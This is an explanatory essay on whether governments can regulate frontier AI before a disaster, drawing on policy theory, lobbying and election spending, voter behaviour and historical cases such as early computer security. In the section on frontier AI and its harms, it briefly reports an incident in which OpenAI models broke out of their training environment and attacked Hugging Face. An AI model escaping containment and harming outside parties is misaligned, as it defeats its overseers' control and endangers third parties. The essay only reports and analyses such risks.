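# Whether governments can regulate frontier AI in time, or only react after a crisis

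## What does it mean to regulate frontier AI "in time"?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. Governments have debated since about 2023 whether to put these models under binding rules. Many people who follow the debate expect no such rules until a disaster forces governments to act, while others point to laws that legislatures passed without one. Both camps use "regulate" and "in time" loosely, and much of their disagreement is about what those terms mean.

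### Frontier AI and the harms at issue

Frontier models are a type of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks, from writing software to analysing scientific results. Training takes so much data and computing power that few firms can afford it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by California's governor, gives as examples the models of Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI, all of which are American or Chinese companies.

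*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable foundation models that *could* have capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety, so a model doesn't qualify just by being the most capable. The definition uses "could" because many safeguards, such as a risk assessment before release, have to apply before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. As a first approximation, the paper suggests covering models trained with more than some very large amount of computing power. It leaves out narrow tools, on the ground that more targeted rules suit them better. One such tool is a drug-discovery program that found over 40,000 candidate toxic molecules when researchers set it to look for them.

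The severe harm people most easily picture is a cyberattack. A model that can write and debug code can also find flaws in other people's software. In a conversation that Gilman recounts in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a possible disaster in which an attack takes down a national power grid or freezes a country's financial system for weeks, and people die because hospitals and medicine deliveries stop working. As Anderljung and colleagues point out, the same skill could help defenders more than attackers, provided that defenders find and patch the flaws first.

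With biological weapons, the worry is that a model could let a non-expert design and make a pathogen. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI described its models in April 2025 as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both judgments rest on the companies' own tests, and neither describes an actual attack.

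Loss of control is the least familiar of these harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) uses the term for models that stray so far outside their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or contain the results. A limited case came to light in July 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, OpenAI models broke out of their training environment during an exercise and attacked the technology firm Hugging Face.

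Experts disagree about how soon the worst versions of these harms could occur, so governments have no agreed deadline. In 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues, some experts placed them decades away, while others thought society-wide damage could come within months.

### Four things that people call regulation

In the summer of 2023, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta voluntarily agreed to follow AI safety rules that the Biden administration had brokered (Fortune, 2023). A company that breaks such a commitment may damage its reputation, but it has not broken any AI law. Google wrote that year that self-regulation is vital but "not enough".

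An executive order is an instruction from a president or governor to the agencies below them. It needs no legislative vote, so a leader can issue it quickly and a successor can cancel it just as quickly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed foundation models until the next administration rescinded it. Such an order can bind a private company only where the government has standing authority, meaning a legal power that officials can use without a new statute.

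A statute is a law that a legislature passes. Courts apply it, and it stays in force after the government that made it leaves office. The European Union's AI Act, which contains rules for foundation models, is a statute. California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, did not become law because Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Even a statute constrains nobody until an authority can detect and punish breaches. Anderljung and colleagues list what an enforced regime needs: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting duties that let the regulator see what developers are doing, and a means of securing compliance, such as a licensing requirement or a supervisor that can impose sanctions. When people disagree about whether governments have already regulated frontier AI, it is often because one side is counting statutes or promises and the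 other only enforcement.

### Why timing is hard

In a 1980 book, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily steer a technology while it is young, but they cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. The internet's first engineers, for example, served a small circle of researchers and gave little thought to hostile users, and security specialists have spent the decades since adding protections that the original design lacked. Bommasani and colleagues draw on this history to argue that early technical choices persist even after risks emerge. Collingridge proposed keeping technologies flexible and the consequences of mistakes small, so that people could correct course as they learned.

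The pacing problem is that technology changes faster than the law that should govern it. Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies are accelerating while the law is, if anything, slowing down, with legislatures gridlocked and courts very slow. Some problems then fall under obsolete rules and others under none. American food law is an example of an obsolete rule. In 1958, when scientists thought carcinogens were rare, Congress banned any food additive that tests found to cause cancer in people or animals. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, which made the ban unworkable as written. Courts would not let agencies exempt trivial risks, and Congress did not update the law until 1996.

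Slow lawmaking and Collingridge's dilemma need different solutions. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still have to know what to put in it, and even perfect foresight would not guarantee that it acted in time. With AI, the two problems combine in what Bommasani and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international scientific report on AI safety. Measures based on thin evidence may turn out useless, but waiting for better evidence may leave no time to act if capabilities improve suddenly.

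### Focusing events, policy windows, crises and warning shots

Much of political scientists' vocabulary for how stalled issues start moving goes back to John Kingdon. In 1984 he described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: problems competing for attention, proposals already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds office and what the public seems to want. A policy window is the short period in which the streams meet and a stalled proposal can become law. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) links the long quiet periods between windows to "policy monopolies", Baumgartner and Jones's term for stable arrangements that control both how people define an issue and who has access to decisions about it.

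A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at once. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses Thomas Birkland's stricter definition, which also requires that the event be relatively rare, that its actual or possible harm fall on an identifiable place or community, and that officials and the public learn of it almost simultaneously. Birkland called these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand which disasters will lead a government to act, and many do not.

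A crisis is any event that causes enough harm or alarm to force an issue to the top of a government's agenda. It need not be sudden. COVID-19 was a crisis, but DeLeo and colleagues concluded that it did not fit the classic definition of a focusing event, because it unfolded slowly, struck everywhere and did not surprise experts. AI could also cause a slow crisis, for instance through a steady rise in fraud.

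A warning shot is an incident that reveals a danger without causing the catastrophe it points to. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) records a stricter sense, in which the warning shot is itself a global catastrophe and does some good by making people fear later ones. The milder sense is more useful for questions of timing, because it leaves open whether governments can learn from a near miss. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is a good example. The reactor partly melted down in 1979, seven years before Chernobyl, and released some radioactive gas, but the harm was too small to measure.

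### A test for "in time"

A rule is in time if it is enforceable and binds developers before the harm it targets becomes possible or irreversible. Judging a particular rule requires three dates: when an authority could first punish a breach, when a model first had the dangerous capability, and when the harm could no longer be undone. A rule that binds developers before the capability exists meets the strict standard. A rule that takes effect after the capability exists but before the harm is irreversible comes too late for the first victims but can still prevent most of the harm.

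Whether a law passed after a crisis can still be "in time" depends on the harm. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which phased in double hulls for tankers. The law came too late for the Alaskan coast but in time to help protect others. Some AI harms cannot be dealt with afterwards. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies, and if humans permanently lost control of AI, nobody would be able to pass a law in response.

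The date a capability appears is also hard to establish because, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected. A workable substitute is the day a developer's own tests no longer rule the capability out, as happened with Claude Opus 4. This works only if the developer tests honestly and tells someone the result. Even a law passed in time can forbid the wrong thing or burden firms that endanger nobody.

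Between the first sign of danger and a working rule lie six stages, each with its own delays.

| Stage | What has to happen | What tends to hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Officials learn of the danger and believe it | Companies hold most of the data; experts disagree |
| Deciding | Leaders choose to spend political effort on it | Competing problems, industry objections, rivalry with other states |
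| Drafting | Officials write down who must do what | Definitions and thresholds for a technology that keeps changing |
| Enacting | The legislature passes the text and the executive signs it | Deadlock or veto |
| Putting into force | Agencies write detailed rules and transition periods run out | Demands for further analysis, lawsuits, postponements |
| Enforcing | An authority inspects, finds breaches and punishes them | Shortage of expert staff, slow courts |

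When the news is that a country "has regulated AI", the country has usually only finished enactment, and the last two stages can take years. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case on conduct that was six years old, and the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

A crisis speeds up some stages of regulation far more than others. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London institute Chatham House, that crises shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes. That helps governments decide on and enact rules, but drafting them requires people who already understand the technology, and enforcing them requires trained inspectors. A parliament cannot produce either in a week, even in a crisis. In the paper's case studies, crisis-driven governance worked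 best where institutions, expertise and monitoring were already in place.

### Two theses and a middle position

Pessimists argue that binding rules come only after disasters. Wilkinson and colleagues defend a version of this view for agreements between states. Governments agreed on international nuclear safety norms after Chernobyl, and on the Basel III rules for banks after the financial crisis of 2007–08. In both cases experts had long understood the risks, but political resistance gave way only after the failure. Wilkinson and colleagues add that the United States sees no reason to constrain its own AI industry by treaty, and that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models. Their argument is strong for treaties but weaker for domestic law, which one country can pass without a rival's consent.

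Russell has reported a starker view from inside the industry. He says the head of an AI company, whom he will not name, told him that governments will not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster", and that this is the best case because the alternative is something larger and irreversible. Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* and Gilman's account both include the story, and NDTV carried a similar statement by Russell in February 2026. The story rests on Russell's report of one anonymous speaker, so it is evidence of what some executives expect but only weak evidence of how legislatures behave. Russell thinks waiting would be a serious mistake. At a Singapore conference covered in Computer Weekly's *AI safety cannot wait for a 'Chernobyl moment', experts warn*, he predicted that after such a disaster the public would demand a shutdown of AI and the trillions invested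 in it would be wasted.

The opposing thesis is that governments do act early, under identifiable conditions. Its defenders can point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission dates from 1975, four years before the Three Mile Island accident. They can also cite Bommasani and colleagues, who argue that evidence includes more than observed harm, because people can reliably predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Some go further and reject the comparison with oil spills and reactor accidents. They argue that those disasters seldom threatened the politicians who put off acting, whereas a loss of control over AI would threaten everyone in power, so governments should come to treat it as they treat a possible war. But politicians would first have to believe in the danger. The thesis also needs its conditions stated in advance, or every early law will count as proof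 and every late one as an exception. Two plausible conditions are an agency that already has the power to act and a danger that someone can measure before it kills anyone.

The European Union enacted its rules for foundation models without an AI disaster to prompt them, so governments can regulate AI before a crisis. But Wilkinson and colleagues observe that most existing measures are limited to transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint, and that few try to constrain the development of frontier capabilities. It is still unclear whether governments can enact such constraints before a disaster.

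A middle position is that smaller incidents may be enough to prompt regulation. Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has compared a serious AI incident, such as an attack on power generation, to Three Mile Island, according to TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off never developing it*. AI Impacts credits the Three Mile Island accident with reinforcing safety regulation that was already tightening. Within the year, the American nuclear industry had also founded its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), though this was self-regulation rather than legislation.

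Research on focusing events gives the middle position some support. DeLeo and colleagues cite findings that one-off events tend not to open policy windows but accumulated experience does, which would make a series of small incidents more effective than a single one. The essayist Gwern is sceptical, arguing that people who promise to take a risk seriously after a "warning shot" can dismiss each harmless incident when it comes, because in practice they apply the term only to whatever happens to convince them.

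Both sides can cite an episode from the summer of 2026. According to Gilman, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because of the cyberattack capabilities it had shown in testing. The government lifted the suspension a couple of weeks later. Russell told Gilman that the White House had quietly begun to discuss with the large AI companies a system like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. He said such a conversation would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

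## Why do warnings seldom lead to action on their own?

Officials can believe a warning and still do nothing. Experts understood the dangers of unsafe reactors and fragile banks for years before Chernobyl and the financial crisis, so a lack of knowledge explains only part of the delay. Ordinary political incentives explain much of the rest.

### Attention is scarce and comes in bursts

A legislature can work on only a few problems at a time, and the public follows fewer still. Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) that public attention to American domestic problems moves through an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the first, conditions are bad but only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people become confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution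 would cost and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored, and by this time another problem is usually causing alarm. In the last stage, the problem gets little attention, with occasional revivals of interest.

Expert warnings mostly come in the first stage of Downs's cycle, before the public takes an interest. He thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than once the public was paying attention. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not inherently dramatic. Frontier AI has fitted this description fairly well so far. Few people have suffered serious harm from it, many find it useful, and a model that passes a safety test makes no news. Frontier AI fits less well if the danger is a catastrophe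 that would strike everyone.

Downs based his idea on observation rather than measurement, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested it in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its own organisations. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, and the peaks came during or just after the height of public concern. Activity then fell, but in the areas with enough data on both sides of the peak, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards than before. Peters and Hogwood acknowledge that reorganising an agency is not the same as changing policy, so this evidence is indirect. Still, it suggests that a short burst of attention can have lasting effects if lawmakers use it to create an institution.

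Government decisions are similarly uneven. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology to describe policies that barely change for years and then change abruptly. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, illustrates this with almost 4,000 annual changes in about sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2008. The great majority were between a 5 percent cut and a 15 percent rise. If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, very large ones would almost never occur, but the data contain many, including some rises above 150 percent.

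One explanation is that people who are confident in an existing policy barely respond to new evidence against it. Baumgartner cites a model by the sociologist John Padgett in which a budget analyst revises an old estimate after receiving new information. How much the estimate moves depends on the analyst's confidence in it, and when that confidence is very high, even good evidence changes almost nothing. A warning adds evidence, whereas a visible failure destroys confidence in the existing policy, which may be why a government can ignore ten reports and then act on one accident. Baumgartner adds that large change also requires a widely accepted alternative. Without a replacement policy ready, a failure is likely to produce only small adjustments.

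The budget pattern is fairly solid. Epp and Baumgartner, in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets*, removed several possible statistical artefacts and found that the pattern's overall shape changed only slightly. Fatke, Breunig and Jones (2020), in *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods*, caution against reading an exact mathematical law into such data. More importantly, the pattern cannot identify what caused any particular jump, and budgets are easier to change than laws. Limited attention matters less where a body has a permanent duty to monitor a danger, or where a statute requires the legislature to revisit the subject on a fixed date.

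### What voters reward

Elected politicians might still act early if voters rewarded them for it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether voters do, using American data on natural disasters such as floods, hurricanes and fires. The data covered the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 and nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. For each county and election, they combined the vote share of the president's party with disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief meant money paid after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, while preparedness meant work done beforehand, such as flood control.

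The comparison uses changes within each county over time and removes nationwide swings, so a county that always votes for one party does not distort it. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the president's party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was the better investment. A 1 percent rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles went with a fall of about 0.105 percent in damage during the next one. That sounds tiny, but damage averaged $47 billion per cycle while preparedness over two cycles cost only $670 million. The calculation is:

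- 1 percent more preparedness costs about $6.7 million;
- 0.105 percent less damage saves about $49.4 million;
- each extra dollar therefore saves about $7.37 within one cycle.

Because flood defences last for years, Healy and Malhotra included later savings, assuming a 4 percent annual interest rate and 6 percent annual wear, and estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15. This estimate is imprecise, since the standard error on the damage estimate is compatible with savings of anywhere between about $1.60 and $13 per dollar in the first cycle. It is also an average over past projects, so the next project might save less. Even the low end would repay the cost, yet the government's spending on preparedness fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief before the 1988 election to 5 cents before the 2004 election.

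The data give only weak support to short-sightedness as an explanation. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when an administration started and finished them within one term, and relief paid in the last year before an election won no more support than relief spread over three years. Voters did reward direct payments to individuals, but relief that went to shared needs such as clearing debris had no measurable effect. Rules for frontier AI would also provide a shared benefit rather than payments to individuals, and when they work, nobody sees the attack or accident they prevented.

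The analogy is limited because a safety law costs the public budget little and people say they want one. In a Gallup poll reported in Gold's (2025) *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 80 percent of American adults favoured keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. By October 2026, 52 percent of registered voters thought companies should pause advanced AI until Congress passed rules, according to a CNBC survey reported in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. But Healy and Malhotra measured votes, and people can give a pollster an opinion without voting on it. In the CNBC survey, 63 percent also opposed an AI data centre within ten miles of their home, which is the sort of local, visible grievance that does affect votes. A politician can satisfy those voters without doing anything about the safety of frontier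 models.

Better information might strengthen the incentive to prepare. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study which found that opponents of such spending tended to lack information or hold misconceptions about it, and that their opposition did not come from a lack of personal experience with disasters. If that holds for AI, publishing the problems that safety tests have caught could help more than describing catastrophes.

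### Concentrated costs and diffuse benefits

Voters also compete with groups that have more at stake. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a large common interest organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little to gain. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $1 billion each and would be worth $30 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $9 billion and the companies would lose $5 billion, so the rule is worth having. But each company has a strong incentive to hire lobbyists to save $1 billion, while no citizen will campaign for $30, especially since the rule would also protect people who didn't campaign.

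The political scientist James Q. Wilson classified policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He used the term "entrepreneurial politics" for policies that impose costs on a few and benefit many, because such laws usually need a skilled advocate to rouse an otherwise passive public. His examples included Ralph Nader, whose campaign against unsafe cars preceded the US vehicle safety law of 1966. Binding safety rules for frontier AI belong in this category, since only a handful of companies would bear the direct costs.

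The companies have quickly expanded their lobbying in Washington. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the third quarter of 2026 it spent $2.11 million, about forty times as much. In the same quarter, the chipmaker Nvidia spent $2.15 million and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, each a company record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Together the three reported $5.79 million, though the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Comparisons between the companies are rough because they use different accounting methods. Older technology firms have spent at this level for longer. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the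 US*, Microsoft has reported at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, and Google regularly reports more than $3 million.

Wilkinson and colleagues say the European Union is retreating from AI safety towards "competitiveness" because of company lobbying, fear of American retaliation and anxiety about stifling growth. The effect of the lobbying alone is hard to isolate, because many European governments wanted growth anyway.

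Lobbying budgets are small compared with the money that AI interests put into the 2026 midterm elections. Most of that money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman were among the main donors to Leading the Future, which wants a single, light set of national rules. Public First supports stricter oversight, and its largest known backer is Anthropic. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports how much each side raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports how much each spent.

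| | Leading the Future | Public First and its allies |
|---|---|---|
| Raised, according to Scripps News | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Reported spending on federal candidates to 20 October, from CNBC figures in UA.News | About $34 million | About $39 million, including other pro-safeguard groups |

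Anthropic's share of the Public First money was about $40 million, roughly seven times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Meta planned to spend a further $65 million on state races, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). The two AI networks were still not the largest spenders. The cryptocurrency industry's committee spent $166 million, and Elon Musk spent more than $445 million.

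Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a group that favours regulation, told reporters that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The table shows otherwise, at least for elections. Olson's logic predicts that the public will struggle to organise, but a few rich donors can still pay for the public's side. Those donors may have their own reasons for giving, and they could stop.

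The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million against him, and an Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million for him. He lost by 35 percent to 39 despite the larger sum spent on his behalf. But money can also intimidate. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, argued that the Leading the Future network wanted to frighten lawmakers out of taking up AI safety at all. That effect would be almost impossible to measure, because spending records don't show when a legislator quietly drops a bill.

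Leading the Future avoided arguing about AI in public. Its advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised "American technology investment" without mentioning AI, and the Los Angeles Times found that the group planned the same approach for other races. Its strategists apparently did not expect a defence of the technology to win votes, which suggests that candidates could weaken the companies' advantage by making AI rules a visible issue. Concentrated money has most influence where few voters are watching, and opposing the rules becomes politically riskier when more voters are.

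### Do the companies want rules?

The AI industry did not uniformly oppose regulation in 2026. One leading developer funded a campaign to elect people who would regulate it. OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter covered security evaluations of its most advanced models and safety oversight, and even Leading the Future says it wants a national regulatory framework. In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta committed at the White House to internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae.

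The counter-reply is regulatory capture, the theory that regulation often ends up serving the companies it was meant to restrain. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it can keep competitors out. A large developer can afford a compliance department that a new company cannot. Companies may also favor national rules as a way to remove stricter local ones. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that a central dispute between the committees is whether Congress should adopt one system that overrides state laws, known as pre-emption. In PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the lobbying is as much about winning an industrial policy that supports the companies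 as about deterring regulation.

The charge of regulatory capture is easy to make and hard to refute, because it can explain both a company's support for a rule and its opposition. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, notes that opponents called extensive testing requirements regulatory capture whenever the requirements matched the safety agendas of leading developers, and that this drew criticism from civil society groups too. Lobbying records cannot settle the matter, because a filing that lists a bill does not show which of its provisions the company supports (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026).

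The details of a proposal are better evidence of a company's motives. A dominant company seeking protection from competitors would be unlikely to ask for a rule that exempts small developers and lets a regulator halt a large developer's release. A rule that companies enforce on themselves, in exchange for the end of state laws, fits the theory of regulatory capture well. The White House commitments, which Trump called "morally binding", have no legal force, so they are weak evidence of which kind of statute the companies would accept. The split within the industry probably makes some federal law more likely before a disaster, but it gives the companies a lot of influence over how strict that law is.

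### How officials receive warnings

Politicians who face none of these pressures still have to decide whom to believe. Richard Betts, an American scholar of intelligence, argued in a 1978 article that some intelligence failures are inevitable. In the best-known surprise attacks, analysts usually had signs of what was coming, and the leaders who read their reports were most often the ones who made the worst mistakes. Those leaders saw warnings mixed with contrary evidence, and many had heard similar alarms before. Issuing more warnings does not solve this problem, because each false alarm makes the next warning less believable. In the spring of 1973, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war and Israel partly mobilised, at considerable expense, but no attack came. That October, Israel's leaders discounted similar signs until hours before Egypt and Syria attacked.

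Researchers who study how to prevent wars and massacres call this the warning-response problem. In January 1994 the commander of the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda cabled headquarters in New York about hidden weapons and an informant who suspected a plan to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Headquarters told him not to raid the weapons stores, and the genocide began in April. The usual explanation is a lack of political will. Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto, in their 2020 book *Warning about War*, object that this puts all the blame on the listener. They argue that persuasion also depends on the political context and on the relationship between the person giving the warning and the listener.

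Leicht, a policy researcher who takes the risks of AI seriously, argued in December 2024 that safety advocates had used up too much of their credibility in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. To justify strict rules, they had to describe dangers that did not yet exist. Their written work was careful about uncertainty, but that caution was lost in hurried meetings and press coverage, and officials remembered the most frightening scenarios. Some came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent threat than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested that the current biological risk was limited, the advocates who had emphasised it lost standing. Early rules also imposed paperwork and costs immediately, while any benefit was years away, which gave opponents time to organise.

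Within about six months of Leicht's article, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own tests had revived the concern about biological weapons, which suggests that some of the warnings in his example were early rather than false. But an official who has stopped listening may not notice the difference. Leicht concedes that his case is weaker if dangerous capabilities arrive suddenly, because there may then be no better time to warn later.

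Accurate warnings can also make an expert look wrong. Suppose an expert correctly says every year that a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening within twelve months. There is a 60 percent chance that nothing will have happened after ten years, and the expert will then look like an alarmist despite having been right. Advocates can limit the damage to their credibility by stating probabilities and dates, and by saying in advance which test results would change their minds. Leicht puts more hope in government AI safety institutes, which had built up expertise with far less political opposition than regulation attracted. Officials may trust a warning from their own technical staff that they would dismiss from a campaigner or from a company describing its own product.

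### The race argument

Even a government that believes a warning may think acting alone is too risky. The most common argument is that the United States must not slow its AI companies while China continues to advance. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the argument's force to the hope that very advanced AI will give the first country to build it an advantage no rival can match, which makes losing the race look like a threat to national survival. They report that opponents of a slowdown or moratorium regularly make this argument. Campaigns use it too. A spokesman for Leading the Future told the Los Angeles Times that the group wanted a framework that creates American jobs while winning the race against China.

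The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each country's best outcome is to advance while the other holds back, and its worst is to hold back alone. Both would be better off showing restraint than racing, but each gains by going faster whatever the other does, so both race.

That conclusion depends on how each country ranks the outcomes. If the main danger is that humans lose control of an advanced system, the country that builds it first may also be the first one harmed. Winning a reckless race is then worse than mutual restraint, and racing makes sense only for a government that expects its rival to race anyway. Each government needs to trust that the other will hold back, and inspections could help if both accepted them. But many people in both capitals doubt that the danger of losing control is real, so they still rank winning the race above mutual restraint.

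The argument is weaker against domestic rules that barely slow development. Requiring companies to report dangerous failures to the government does not give China a lead, and requiring them to protect their models from theft helps preserve an American one. China has also had binding rules for public generative AI services since 2023, although these deal largely with content. Rivalry can even justify new restrictions, such as American controls on the export of advanced chips. Anthropic and Nvidia both reported lobbying on export controls in the third quarter of 2026.

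Countries far behind the leaders face a different form of this pressure. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that many developing countries prioritize access to American or Chinese technology over making their own rules. When it took office, the British government promised to regulate AI, but it then focused on attracting American investment.

The US government suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 despite the race argument, but American officials already treated cyberattacks as a national security issue. The suspension was also too short to show how much delay Washington would accept for safety.

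## How did governments respond to earlier warnings about dangerous technologies?

Experts had warned about insecure computers for sixteen years before an American president asked about them. A stricter American drug law had been before Congress for four years when a medicine killed more than a hundred people. With aviation security, fuel pipelines and nuclear power, too, well-informed people described the danger and a government acted mainly after some event. The five cases differ in what kind of event prompted action and in how long the resulting rules took to start working.

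### Computer security

In April 1967 Willis Ware gave a conference paper, *Security and Privacy in Computer Systems* (1967), about computers shared by many users. Ware headed the computer science department at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force. A standalone computer in a locked room was fairly safe, but once users could reach it over telephone lines, a skilled intruder could get into other people's files. Ware wrote that "deliberate attempts to penetrate such computer systems must be anticipated", and he listed weak points in the hardware, software, staff and telephone lines. He also thought that existing laws might not adequately protect private data, and that it might need a monitoring and enforcement body like the one that guarded military secrets.

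The Defense Department was then about to build ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyberwarfare, a senior official took Ware's paper to Lawrence Roberts, the network's chief scientist, who begged him not to add a security requirement. Roberts said it would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. He had a point, since his team was struggling to make the network work at all. He also thought, correctly, that the Soviet Union was decades from building anything similar.

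Secrecy also held back the warning. Ware chaired a Pentagon committee on computer security, but he recalled in a note to *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (2000) that its report stayed classified for nine years. In *Security and Privacy in the 80s* (1980), he described progress outside a few defence installations as "very slow into the 70s". The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, knew more than anyone about the flaws. According to Kaplan, its managers were reluctant to fix them because other countries used the same equipment and the flaws made it easier to spy on them.

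This changed because President Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later, Reagan asked his top general whether that could happen. The general returned within a week and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". He could answer so quickly because the official he consulted had once worked at the NSA and already knew. Ware had advised the screenwriters, so the film partly repeated his own warning.

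Reagan signed a directive on computer security, NSDD-145, on 17 September 1984, fifteen months after the screening. The index entry for the CIA's copy of *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) gives the date 1 September 1983. If that date is right, officials had a text within three months and spent the next year getting it approved. They could also build on an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications, which NSDD-145 replaced.

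The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) ordered agencies to protect government systems but offered private companies only encouragement, advice and help. That is narrower than Kaplan's account, in which the directive put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country. But it did let the NSA's director approve all security standards, and many in Congress did not want a spy agency in that role. Representative Jack Brooks wrote a bill to take it away. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit office, told legislators in *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987) that the directive already addressed much of the bill's purpose, which suggests that the main dispute was over who should be in charge. The bill, which Reagan signed in January 1988, gave responsibility for unclassified federal systems to a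 civilian standards bureau.

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one machine to the next. It reached up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers, according to GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). University experts removed it from most sites within two days, but they struggled to coordinate because nobody was responsible for security across the network. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency funded the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. The team could send out warnings and repairs but had no power to make anyone install them. Seven months after the worm, GAO found that there was still no body with overall responsibility for security and recommended creating one.

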